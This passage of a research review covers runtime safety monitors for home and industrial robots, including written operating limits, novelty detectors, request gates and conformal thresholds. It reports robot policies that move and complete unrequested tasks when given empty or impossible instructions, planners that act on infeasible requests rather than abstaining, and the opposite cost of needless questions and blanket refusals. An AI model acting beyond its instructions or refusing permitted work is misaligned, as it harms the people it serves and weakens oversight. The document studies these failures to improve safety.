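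The researchers tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The failure rate was 8% when UNISafe corrected the actions and 82% with the same kind of filter but no measure of uncertainty. The 8% may not hold in ordinary play, because the replayed actions did not respond to the corrections as a policy or a person would, and the towers all had roughly the same arrangement of blocks.

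A larger simulated test shows the cost. The robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row supports separating uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. Using ordinary variance prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. The benefit also depends on the policy. When a diffusion policy replaced the first one, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%.

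UNISafe does not guarantee that the robot will avoid failure, because the conformal bound covers only the uncertainty threshold and the planner is itself a trained network. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses a milder response. A small network compares the latest camera image with the future the policy predicted, and when the match is poor, the robot drops the rest of its action chunk and plans again.

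### When prediction error misleads

Prediction error gives no warning of a strange event that the world model predicts well. Half a second into lifting the heavy box, the model's input includes the sagging arm. If the model correctly predicts that the arm will keep sagging, its error returns to normal while the robot still holds a box that it cannot carry safely. Huang and colleagues suspect that their score works less well when the history is already abnormal. With the fixed camera, their score detected three of 20 runs in which the needle started in an unusual place, while logpZO, which does not use history, detected 19. They suggest using both scores.

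Prediction error, like the novelty scores built from training recordings, measures how far conditions are from the training data, not from the validated conditions. The difference grows with broader training, because a world model trained on video from thousands of buildings may predict accurately in buildings where the robot was never validated.

A model can also have a low error because it mostly continues the motion in the image. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that such a model may barely respond to the robot's actions. Huang and colleagues' model still detected 83.4% of failures without receiving any commands, so much of its signal came from the flow of images. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) describes a check that scores the same resulting image against the action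 that produced it, no action, and the opposite action, then compares the differences between the scores with the effect of changing a colour. A maker could run this test before relying on a monitor to detect altered physics.

A poor model can cause false alarms because its prediction errors are high even in normal use. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), errors typically rise late in a run and near contact, so a detector may raise an alarm from that trend alone. A higher threshold stops those alarms but also hides real faults during a grasp, when many of them occur. Some researchers adjust the threshold as the world model proves wrong, which a later section examines.

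Harmless changes and chance events can also produce large prediction errors. In the simulated task with the T-shaped block, Ward and colleagues found that uncertainty rose both when they reduced the friction and when they painted the block orange or green. They acknowledge that a new background colour may cause false alarms. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested a simulated agent that turned back when its world model became uncertain. Of 145 such turns, 143 happened in rooms the researchers had changed, so the method detected change precisely, but in one of those rooms they had only repainted the walls.

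It is also uncertain how often a learned model is needed. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average of the readings over an episode and their similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard simulated tests, this matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. RAPT's range check likewise caught 15 of the 24 real disturbances, one fewer than the learned checks. These results concern joint and body readings, though, and a range check on camera pixels would do little to detect a slipping ring.

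Other researchers keep the world model but replace the error score. *FARM* (2026) trains a small network to recognise failures from the internal signals of an unaltered world model, and *Foresight* (2026) does something similar with a world model's predicted states. Both therefore need recorded failures, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. *Foresight* also notes that large world models are hard to run on the robot itself, especially for fast tasks, because they need a lot of computation and add delay.

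## The view that operating limits should be written down and checked

Most of the scores described so far come from a trained network, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network which conditions its robot is allowed to operate in. Engineers with a background in machine safety instead list the operating conditions, give each one a limit that a sensor can measure, and have the robot check the limits while it runs. Writing the limits down makes an audit possible, because an inspector can then ask which tests support each limit and what the robot does when it crosses one.

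The idea comes from automated driving. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers in that field moved from treating the operational design domain as a fixed description to checking it at run time, so that a vehicle can reduce its functions before ordinary driving becomes unsafe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that a vehicle in open surroundings will inevitably leave its domain. It therefore divides the safety case into claims that an inspector can examine separately: the vehicle classifies each condition correctly, recognises an exit by comparing the current conditions with the permitted ones, and responds to an exit with a safe manoeuvre.

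### Five conditions for one robot

Suppose the maker of the home robot writes down five conditions. The figures are illustrative:

| Condition | Sensor reading | Validated limit | Alarm point | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light level | Light sensor on the mast | At least 40 lux | Below 50 lux | Stop and ask for more light |
| Floor slope | Tilt sensor in the base | Up to 3° | Above 2.5° | Back up to level floor |
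| Payload | Force sensor in the wrist | Up to 2 kg | Above 1.8 kg | Lower the object again |
| Approved object | Camera and a trained classifier | On the list | Classifier score below 0.95 | Leave the object and ask |
| Person within reach | Laser scanner in the base | Nobody within 0.8 m | Anyone within 1.3 m | Stop the arm |

The margin is the gap between the limit and the alarm point, and its size depends on what can go wrong between them. The light sensor might read 10 lux too high, so an alarm at 50 protects a limit of 40. For a person approaching the arm, the margin covers the distance they walk while it stops, which is 0.48 m at 1.6 metres per second if the arm needs 0.3 seconds. An inspector would also ask how often the scanner itself fails, and machinery standards set reliability levels for safety functions to address this.

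### Rules with time windows

The light may drop below 50 lux for a moment when someone walks past the lamp. To avoid stopping each time, the maker can write "stop if the light stays below 50 lux for more than one second". If x(s) is the light level at time s, the monitor computes at every moment t

ρ(t) = max<sub>t−1 ≤ s ≤ t</sub> x(s) − 50

and raises an alarm when ρ is negative. If the brightest reading in the last second was 46 lux, ρ is −4 and the robot stops. If a passing shadow took the light from 120 to 35 lux for half a second, the brightest reading is still 120, ρ is 70, and the robot carries on.

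If the robot stops only after the light has stayed below 50 lux for one second, it works in the dark for that second, and a lamp that flickers above 50 lux twice a second never triggers the rule. The same delay would be dangerous in the rule about people, because a walker covers 1.6 m in one second, which is more than the alarm distance.

Operating limits can be written in temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always" (G), "at some point" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary conditions. For example, G F<sub>[0,1]</sub>(x ≥ 50) means that, from any moment, the light level x reaches at least 50 lux within the next second. A rule's robustness, ρ, measures how far the robot is from breaking it, so the robot could slow down when ρ falls to 20 and stop when it falls below 0.

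The logic can also express order, which a list of separate limits cannot. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must not drop an object until it has moved it to a deposit box. Opening the gripper is acceptable only after the move, so a fixed limit on the gripper would not work.

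Software can check operating limits automatically. *VeriODD* (2025) translates a written domain and the current conditions into a form that a solver, a program for deciding logical questions, can check. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) adds run-time monitoring and enforcement to commands in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots.

### A written domain for farm machines

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scheme for writing the list in farming. Any type of condition not on the list is outside the domain. If a type is listed, every variety of it is inside unless the list narrows it further. For example, "tractors" covers all tractors, while "green tractors under 200 kW" covers fewer. Under this rule, a home robot's list that omits stairs excludes them, but a list that includes "glasses" also covers thin-stemmed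 glasses.

The scheme also covers conditions that the machine itself changes. An entry for such a condition gives a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, a crop is 70 cm high until the cutter bar passes and 20 cm high afterwards. A home mopping robot would need a similar entry for the wet floor behind it.

To find gaps, the researchers compare the list with short imagined scenes. Their example is a tractor that cultivates harvested fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain, snow or hail falls. They limit slopes to 10% after imagining a scene in the foothills of the Alps, exclude snow and frozen ground after imagining a snow-covered field, and require 50 m of visibility after imagining a foggy one. After six scenes, they have narrowed the domain from Europe to Germany and from any cultivator to one model. They consider the list verified when nobody can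 think of a scene that would change it, so its completeness depends on what the people checking it can imagine.

In one scene, a very tall person stands partly hidden at the edge of the field. Felske and colleagues suppose that the tractor's detector might mistake anyone 2 m or taller for a tree, so they exclude such people from the domain. A tall person can still walk in front of the tractor, and if the detector classifies that person as a tree, it will not report that the tractor has left its domain. They describe their examples as highly simplified, and they tested neither a machine nor a run-time monitor.

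### Task safety contracts

A list of surroundings doesn't cover what people ask the robot to do. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that sets limits for each request to a robot that gets its plans from a large language model. A language model first looks for hazards in the request, the room and what is known about the person served. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, drawing on the ISO standard for personal care robots. It applies fixed rules to authorise the request, reject it or refer it to the user, and never authorises a request with a hazard that has no template.

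For an authorised request, the templates supply a contract with three parts. If the request were to carry a full kettle to the sofa, the contract might read:

- Invariant (must hold throughout): the kettle stays within 10° of upright.
- Guard (must hold before a particular action): the lid is shut before the robot lifts the kettle.
- Abort condition (halts the robot at once): a person comes within 1.3 m.

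A solver checks the robot's plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor checks it again during the task. After a violation, the robot halts and the monitor blocks all further actions. However, the monitor runs only before and after each action. If carrying the kettle across the room is a single ten-second action, the monitor would not detect a child who walks up halfway through until the robot had arrived. Evaluating the rule at every sensor reading would let the monitor detect the child during the action.

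On a set of 230 test commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o on its own authorised no unsafe commands, but only 51.8% of the safe ones. A gate that authorises 3% of unsafe commands in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of authorising none in a test of 100. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, although a system that blocked everything would have scored the same.

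All these figures are for the gate, which acts before the robot moves. Obi and colleagues also ran the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but they give no figures, so the rate at which contracts catch violations during a task is still unmeasured.

### Conditions that only another network can check

Four of the home robot's five conditions can be checked with a simple sensor and a comparison. The fifth, "the object is on the approved list", needs a trained network to recognise the object. The network may give a thin-stemmed glass a high score as an approved tumbler, so the check can be wrong even though the rule is exact. The safety case in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* has the same problem with snow, because a detector that misses too much heavy snowfall leaves the vehicle driving in conditions that its list forbids.

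*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural novelty detectors out of its method because a learned detector would need its own training and evidence of safety, and so its own operational design domain. Checking that second domain might require another detector.

A maker can avoid an endless series of checks on checks by choosing conditions that a simple sensor can measure. If tests show that the object classifier works from 40 lux upwards and within 1.5 m, a light sensor and a range finder can check both limits. A printed tag on every approved cup would go further, because a robot that fails to read a tag refuses the cup, which is safer than accepting an unapproved one. Tags don't help with a person, a puddle or a visitor's glass left where a tagged one belongs.

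Kapoor and colleagues accept the learned network and make the condition easier to write. To define "the gripper is holding the object", an engineer supplies reference images of it. The condition counts as true when the current image's features, taken from a pretrained image network, lie within a distance ε of the nearest reference. Temporal logic operators then work as before. To set ε, they can use conformal prediction on labelled examples of the condition, so that the guarantee limits how often the monitor misses the condition rather than how often it raises false alarms. In a simulated driving task, this raised the share of true cases recognised from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of positive reports that were correct from 87% to 79%.

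They also compared their written rules with two novelty scores, logpZO and PCA-kmeans, on simulated robot arms. The rules had an average F1 of 0.817, logpZO 0.790 and PCA-kmeans 0.751. F1 combines missed cases and false reports, and a perfect monitor scores 1. This is weak evidence for writing limits down, because logpZO did better on one of the three tasks (0.992 against 0.961) and the rules also relied on learned features. On recordings of five real robot tasks, the rules recovered the order of the stages in all but one, where the stages looked too much alike.

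Rules that span a time window are harder to check when the input is an estimate. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) checks timed rules from camera images with a statistical guarantee. Its simpler monitor estimates only the present values and pieces the history together from them. This monitor is easier to train but becomes overcautious over long windows, where a monitor that estimates the robustness of the timed conditions directly gave bounds up to four times tighter.

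### What each approach catches

The opening section described four ways in which a home robot can leave its validated conditions. No experiment covers all four, so the entries below are expectations from how the two approaches work:

| Change | Written limits | Novelty detection on camera images | How a reviewer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings: a moved table and a dark curtain | Miss both, unless the room becomes too dark | Probably flags the curtain, even if the robot copes | Read the list; hang several curtains and count alarms |
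| Object: a thin-stemmed glass | Catch it if the classifier rejects it | May miss it, since it alters a small patch of the picture | Offer look-alikes of approved objects and count how many pass |
| Task: a full kettle to the sofa | Catch it if the list or a contract covers tasks | Misses it, since the picture is ordinary | Send requests that are not on the list |
| Robot: a camera that points too low | Miss it, unless the list includes a camera check | May miss it, since the picture still shows a kitchen | Tilt the camera by known angles and record the alarms |

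A reviewer can find gaps in a written list of operating limits by reading it. If the list doesn't mention the camera, the reviewer can ask for a line about it, and the robot could then look at a mark on its own base every morning and compare the mark's position with the factory setting. Finding gaps in a novelty detector requires tests, and a detector that reacts well to five curtains may not react well to a sixth.

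Researchers on the data-driven side reply that the dangerous condition is usually one that nobody listed, such as cooking oil on the floor, and that a reviewer who didn't think of oil either won't notice the omission. Obi and colleagues concede that rule-checking in general covers only what its engineers thought to check and is "structurally blind to everything else." Agia's Sentinel monitor needs no list, only successful runs and a description of the task. Neither side appears to have counted how many robot accidents began with an unlisted condition, so "usually" is a guess. But people within the robot's reach, who are among the most serious hazards, are on everyone's list.

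Defenders of written limits can answer that the list excludes whatever it does not mention, so oil on the floor is outside the domain. This rule determines whether the robot was allowed to operate there. But to stop, the robot must detect that something unlisted is present, which is the job of a novelty detector. Enforcing the rule therefore requires novelty detection.

### Testing the two together

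No published study appears to have run both a monitor that checks written limits and a learned novelty detector on the same physical robot. The closest work comes from aviation. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), from the German Aerospace Center, reports flight tests in which checking the operating domain during flight appeared to help both safety and performance. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) proposes using both kinds of monitor for future air taxis.

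*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares written operating limits with a novelty monitor on a network that finds the runway in landing images. The written limits covered the aircraft's position and angles, such as a roll of at most 10°. The novelty monitor measured the brightness, saturation, disorder and amount of edges in each image and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training data, so it is closer to RAPT's range check than to logpZO. Another monitor examined the network's internal values just before its output.

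The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The paper gives results as shares of all images, from which one can work out the usual two rates:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | 23% | 20% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% |
| Both | 37% | 34% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because combining them gains nearly as much as the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since monitors that rejected images at random would show a similar pattern. One that rejected a fifth of the images would catch about a fifth of the errors, and two together would catch about 36%. Only the check on internal values did clearly better than chance.

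The table counts an alarm as a mistake if the network still finds the runway, even when the aircraft is outside the permitted angles and has therefore left its domain. This scoring is unfair to the written limits, but they had the advantage of perfect inputs, since the image files recorded the aircraft's exact position.

The researchers also corrupted the images with glare, blur, fog and noise. The written-limit monitor could not detect these changes because the recorded position and angles stayed the same. The written limits included clear daylight and no fog, but the data set had no weather sensor readings to check them against. The novelty monitor caught every error under the strongest glare, but only by rejecting every image. Under moderate blur like that produced by frosted glass, it caught 16% of the errors.

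The case for using both therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Force, tilt and distance sensors can enforce limits that an inspector understands, and a novelty score may detect some of what those limits leave out. Since novelty alarms are more often harmless than breaches of a written limit, they could trigger a milder response, such as slowing down, while a breach stops the arm. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* offers a way to combine the two by training a monitor to predict from observable readings whether a system is about to leave its domain. Novelty alarms can also improve the written limits. If dark curtains keep setting off the home robot's detector, its maker can test the robot with dark curtains and write down the result.

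## The view that the robot should ask or decline when a request is outside its tasks

When a child asks a home robot to carry a full kettle to the sofa, only the words it receives are different, so its camera and sensors give no warning. Some researchers therefore have the robot check the request before it moves, and ask when it is unsure what the person wants. This is also the least hurried time to check, because a robot that has not started cannot spill anything while it waits for a slow vision-language model to answer.

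### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that get their plans from a large language model. Such a model may propose a wrong plan with high confidence. The probability it assigns to a whole sentence is a poor guide to whether the plan is right, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. KnowNo avoids this effect of length by presenting possible plans as a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a single letter.

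Suppose a blue mug and a white mug stand on the table, and the owner says "put the mug in the dishwasher". The language model receives a text description of the scene, the request and a few examples from other scenes, and it writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed, shuffles the five, and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities of the five letters serve as confidences. With made-up numbers:

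| Option | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Put the blue mug in the dishwasher | 0.46 |
| Put the white mug in the dishwasher | 0.38 |
| Put both mugs in the dishwasher | 0.09 |
| Put the plate in the dishwasher | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 |

The maker sets the cut-off by conformal prediction. The maker collects earlier requests, has a person mark the correct option for each, and records the confidence c<sub>i</sub> that the model gave to that option. Each request's score is 1 − c<sub>i</sub>, and ε is the share of errors that the maker tolerates. With 19 requests and ε = 15%, the maker takes the 17th-lowest score (20 × 0.85 = 17), which belongs to the request with the third-lowest confidence. If the three lowest confidences were 0.08, 0.17 and 0.25, the cut-off is 0.25.

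Both single mugs pass this cut-off, so the robot asks which one the owner means. If the owner had said "the blue mug", that option might have had a confidence of 0.93, and the robot would have started at once. With ε = 5%, the cut-off would drop to 0.08, and the question would also include "both mugs". A stricter target therefore makes the robot ask more often and offer more options.

Most monitors bound the rate of false alarms, but KnowNo bounds the rate of errors and does not limit how many questions the robot asks. Because a small calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and tighten the cut-off until the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. In multi-step tasks, they score each calibration run by its lowest confidence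 in a correct step, much as other monitors use one peak score per rollout.

The bound holds only if new requests resemble the calibration requests, the person answers correctly, the text description covers the relevant objects, and the arm carries out the chosen step.

### KnowNo on real robots

In one hardware test, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects. Many of the requests were deliberately vague, and some had a dangerous reading, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter. Simple Set, a method used for comparison, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a fixed level. The researchers tuned that level in simulation so that Simple Set's share of correct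 plans matched KnowNo's.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The targets were 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen, and KnowNo's plans met both. Its rate of completed tasks in the kitchen was below the target because the arm carried out only about 86% of its steps successfully, and the bound covers only the plans. Asking helped, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of sorting trials. In a third test, with two arms and only ambiguous requests, it succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. These rates of asking come from requests chosen to be unclear. In simulation,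 with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help with about 18% of requests in which only the name of an object or colour was unusual, and with 79% of those in which the number of objects was vague.

*Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that KnowNo keeps its success rate high but is too conservative, with a very high rate of needless questions. The paper's own method guides the language model's reasoning before the model picks the plausible options, and it produced the exact set of correct options more often than KnowNo. In the version compared here, the model picks the options directly, so the method lacks KnowNo's statistical bound on errors.

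A weaker language model also makes KnowNo ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain letters whatever the options were, KnowNo still reached its target, but it asked for help on about 86% of kitchen requests instead of 67%.

KnowNo can also fail to ask when it should. In one scene with a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. Only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it" passed the cut-off, so the robot would have acted without asking. The guess was correct, and the bound allows such guesses as long as few enough of them are wrong.

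KnowNo has a more basic problem when a robot is outside its domain. It determines only which action the person wants, and its calibration labels record only that. If the child asks the robot to put the kettle on the sofa, "carry the kettle to the sofa" may well get a confidence of 0.95. It would be the only option left, and it would be correct by KnowNo's standard. When several options remain, the person can halt the robot, but that person is often the one who made the request.

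### Which requests call for a question and which for a refusal

When a robot doesn't know which mug its owner means, it can ask, and the owner can answer in one word. Asking "which mug?" doesn't help if the request is to put a chair inside a mug, because no answer would make the chair fit. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) give a useful taxonomy of requests that a robot should not simply carry out. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images from robotics data sets with 6,069 such requests. They tested six vision-language models as planners and counted both refusals and clarifying questions as abstaining.

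The benchmark does not separate questions from refusals, so the third column below is a judgement made for this report. The averages are calculated from the paper's counts for each model.

| Category | Example | Suitable response | Average of six models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several in view | Ask | 3% | 6% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | Ask | 12% | 24% |
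| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | Ask | 25% | 60% |
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with none in view | Search, or decline | 41% | 75% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", which is off | Decline and explain | 12% | 29% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | Decline | 9% | 26% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | Decline | 18% | 45% |
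| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | Decline | 24% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of requests, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%. Models abstained on about 12% of the requests that a clarifying question would resolve, and on about 25% of the others. They did worst when two or more objects fit the same description, the case KnowNo was built for. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of requests with no reasoning and on 9.8% at its highest reasoning setting.

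Yeke and colleagues had a language model sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have abstained but planned an action. In the largest group, 964 of about 5,300 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily among several possible targets. In 430 cases, the plan involved an object that was not in the scene. Some plans worked around a missing sense, for instance by squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch.

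These low scores partly reflect the instructions. The default prompt asked the models what they would do "to complete the task" and never mentioned declining. When the researchers added a list of reasons to abstain, the rate on a sample of 1,000 requests rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models can therefore spot many of these problems when told to look for them. But the list had one line for each of the eight categories, so the result is weak evidence about problems that aren't listed. The benchmark also contains no request that a robot ought to carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the figures don't show how many reasonable requests the new prompt would block.

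A robot that can decline may give up too early. *VLN-NF* (2026) studied simulated robots that search buildings for objects, some of which were not there, and reports that simply adding a "not found" action can have this effect. A robot cannot establish from a single picture that an object is absent, so it has to explore first. RoboAbstention uses one still image per request, which makes a missing rubber duck look like a clear reason to decline, but in a home the duck may be in another room.

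### Policies that never hold still

All these planners work in words, and a separate policy then moves the arm. Many newer robots pass the person's instruction straight to a VLA, with no planner to decline it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what such policies do when the instruction is empty, meaningless or impossible, in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They point out that training pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement. Some makers delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy gets no examples of not acting.

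The experiments, published in October 2026, took place in simulation, in one kitchen layout with ten possible tasks. The researchers ran six trained models from 200 starting positions each and changed only the instruction. With an empty instruction, every model moved the arm in every episode. Five of the six completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth completed almost none, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes.

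Two of the checkpoints were versions of GR00T, NVIDIA's open model for general-purpose robots. When the researchers gave them a valid instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, so the instruction did affect what they did. When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", they held still in none of 400 episodes, and in 61.0% and 73.0% of them they completed some other task available in the kitchen.

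Blocking all movement until a command arrives would prevent a robot from acting without an instruction, but any stray sentence from a badly configured microphone would still let it move. The policy π<sub>0.5</sub> completed a task in 173 of 200 episodes when given the instruction "xxx", compared with 188 when given no instruction.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before every instruction. This stopped none of the six checkpoints, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before.

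The most successful method was a gate that checks, before the robot starts, whether the instruction affects the planned actions. The policy computes one action chunk for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction, using the same image and the same random noise. If the two are nearly equal, the instruction has had little effect and the gate keeps the arm still. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the same instruction ten times with different noise from each of 50 starting positions, and took the 95th percentile of the differences between the resulting chunks. For one GR00T checkpoint the threshold was 1.18. The median difference from the empty-instruction chunk was 2.67 for real instructions, 0.23 for "do something" and 0.18 for "xxx".

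On five of the six checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of episodes without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of real instructions. On the sixth, π<sub>0.5</sub>, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes. The calibration set included the positions used for testing, which may make the results look somewhat better than they should. The gate also decides only once, and by step 75 of an episode, chunks for different real instructions had become so similar that a later check would have stopped valid tasks too.

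The researchers did not run the gate on impossible instructions. It measures whether the words change the first movement, and "paint the cabinet red" may well change it, so there is no reason to expect the gate to help. The third remedy, which they did test on a related case, was to train a GR00T model to hold still when the instruction contained no task. The model completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. When an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, the retrained models moved every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the model without this training.

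These results come from simulations of one kitchen, and only the two GR00T checkpoints received the impossible instructions. Nothing in the results suggests that such a policy would refuse the request involving the kettle. Jang and colleagues conclude that something outside the policy must guarantee that a command is intended, feasible and appropriate. SafeGate, the request filter described in the previous section, works outside the policy, but it looks for hazards, and a harmless request can still be outside everything the maker tested.

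### Capable and validated

Suppose the maker of the GR00T robot had tested only nine of the ten kitchen tasks it was trained to do from demonstrations. The policy would probably carry out the tenth about as reliably as the others. Neither its movements nor its internal signals would show that the task was untested, because training determines what the robot can do but doesn't give the network a record of which tasks someone checked.

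For the same reason, better models do not solve this problem. A more capable language model may plan the kettle trip sensibly, and a more capable policy may complete it. The model's confidence would rise because it was right more often, but that confidence would not show whether anyone had measured how often the kettle spills when a child stands in the way. The RoboAbstention categories do not cover this case either. "Missing capability" includes a robot that cannot smell, but not one that has a suitable arm and no test results.

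Asking the owner is the right response to an ambiguous request, such as when the robot can't tell which mug they want. But the owner does not know whether the maker tested the robot with boiling water, so their approval adds no evidence that it is safe. If the robot asks anyone about that, it should ask someone who can see the test record.

The direct remedy is to keep the list of validated tasks outside the model and decline whatever is not on it, following the rule that Felske and colleagues proposed for farm machines. A program can then look up "load the dishwasher" without judging its difficulty. Matching a spoken request to an entry is the hard part, because people phrase the same task in many ways. It needs a language model, such as the one in *OGAM* that rewrites requests in a standard form. A request may also match a listed task but involve objects or places for which the task was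 not validated. "Put these in the dishwasher" is a validated task for mugs, but the same sentence may refer to thin-stemmed glasses. The list therefore has to name tasks together with their objects and places.

A maker could calibrate the matching step with conformal prediction. People would write a few hundred requests that are off the list, and the maker would set the cut-off so that at most 5% of them pass as validated tasks. This bounds the error that matters, which is accepting an off-list request, but only for requests like the ones those people wrote, and a child's request may be different.

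General-purpose robots are the strongest case against such a strict rule, because people buy them for tasks that the maker did not foresee. A robot that declines everything new will be safe but not very useful. One compromise is to let the response depend on what could go wrong, so that the robot tries an unlisted task with a towel but declines one with a kettle. This still requires deciding which unlisted tasks are harmless, and a language model would often make that decision.

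The maker can also extend the list by testing, which is slower. To claim with 95% confidence that the robot spills the kettle on fewer than one trip in twenty, the maker needs 59 trips in a row without a spill, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%. A language model can report a confidence of 0.95 without any such testing.

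## Do calibrated thresholds hold after conditions change?

Conformal thresholds bound the false alarm rate on the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is no longer true once a robot leaves the conditions it was validated for. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues note that robots in use often violate this assumption, and they try to fix the problem. Researchers disagree about how much the violation matters.

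### What the bound covers

The bound limits false alarms in normal use so that the owner doesn't switch the monitor off. Outside normal use, the monitor is meant to raise an alarm. Some researchers therefore limit their guarantees to normal use. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies its guarantee only to successful runs in familiar conditions and relies on experiments for everything else. Agia likewise derives his guarantee for unchanged conditions.

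On this reading, the threshold works like a statistical test of whether a home resembles the calibration homes. If the actual false alarm rate in familiar homes is 5%, three or more alarms in ten successful runs would happen in such a home only about 1% of the time, so a maker who sees that many has good evidence that the new home is different.

This defence is sound, but a threshold that is correct in familiar homes can still be useless in slightly different ones. Suppose the peak scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution, and the maker sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. If a dark curtain raises every peak by one standard deviation, 26% of successful runs will exceed the threshold, and if it raises them by two, 64% will. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their towel tests.

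The bound also doesn't guarantee an alarm when the robot leaves the conditions it was validated for. If the score doesn't change in the new home, the monitor raises no alarm, even if the robot no longer works there.

### Thresholds set from few runs

A threshold from a small calibration set can be well off its target even if conditions don't change. In the earlier example, the threshold was the largest peak of 19 successful runs. Coverage, the share of new successful runs that stay below the threshold, averages 95% across such calibration sets. If the runs are independent, the chance that coverage is below x is x<sup>19</sup>, which equals 0.1 at about x = 0.886. So in one calibration out of ten, the monitor flags more than about 11.4% of successful runs, over twice the intended 5%.

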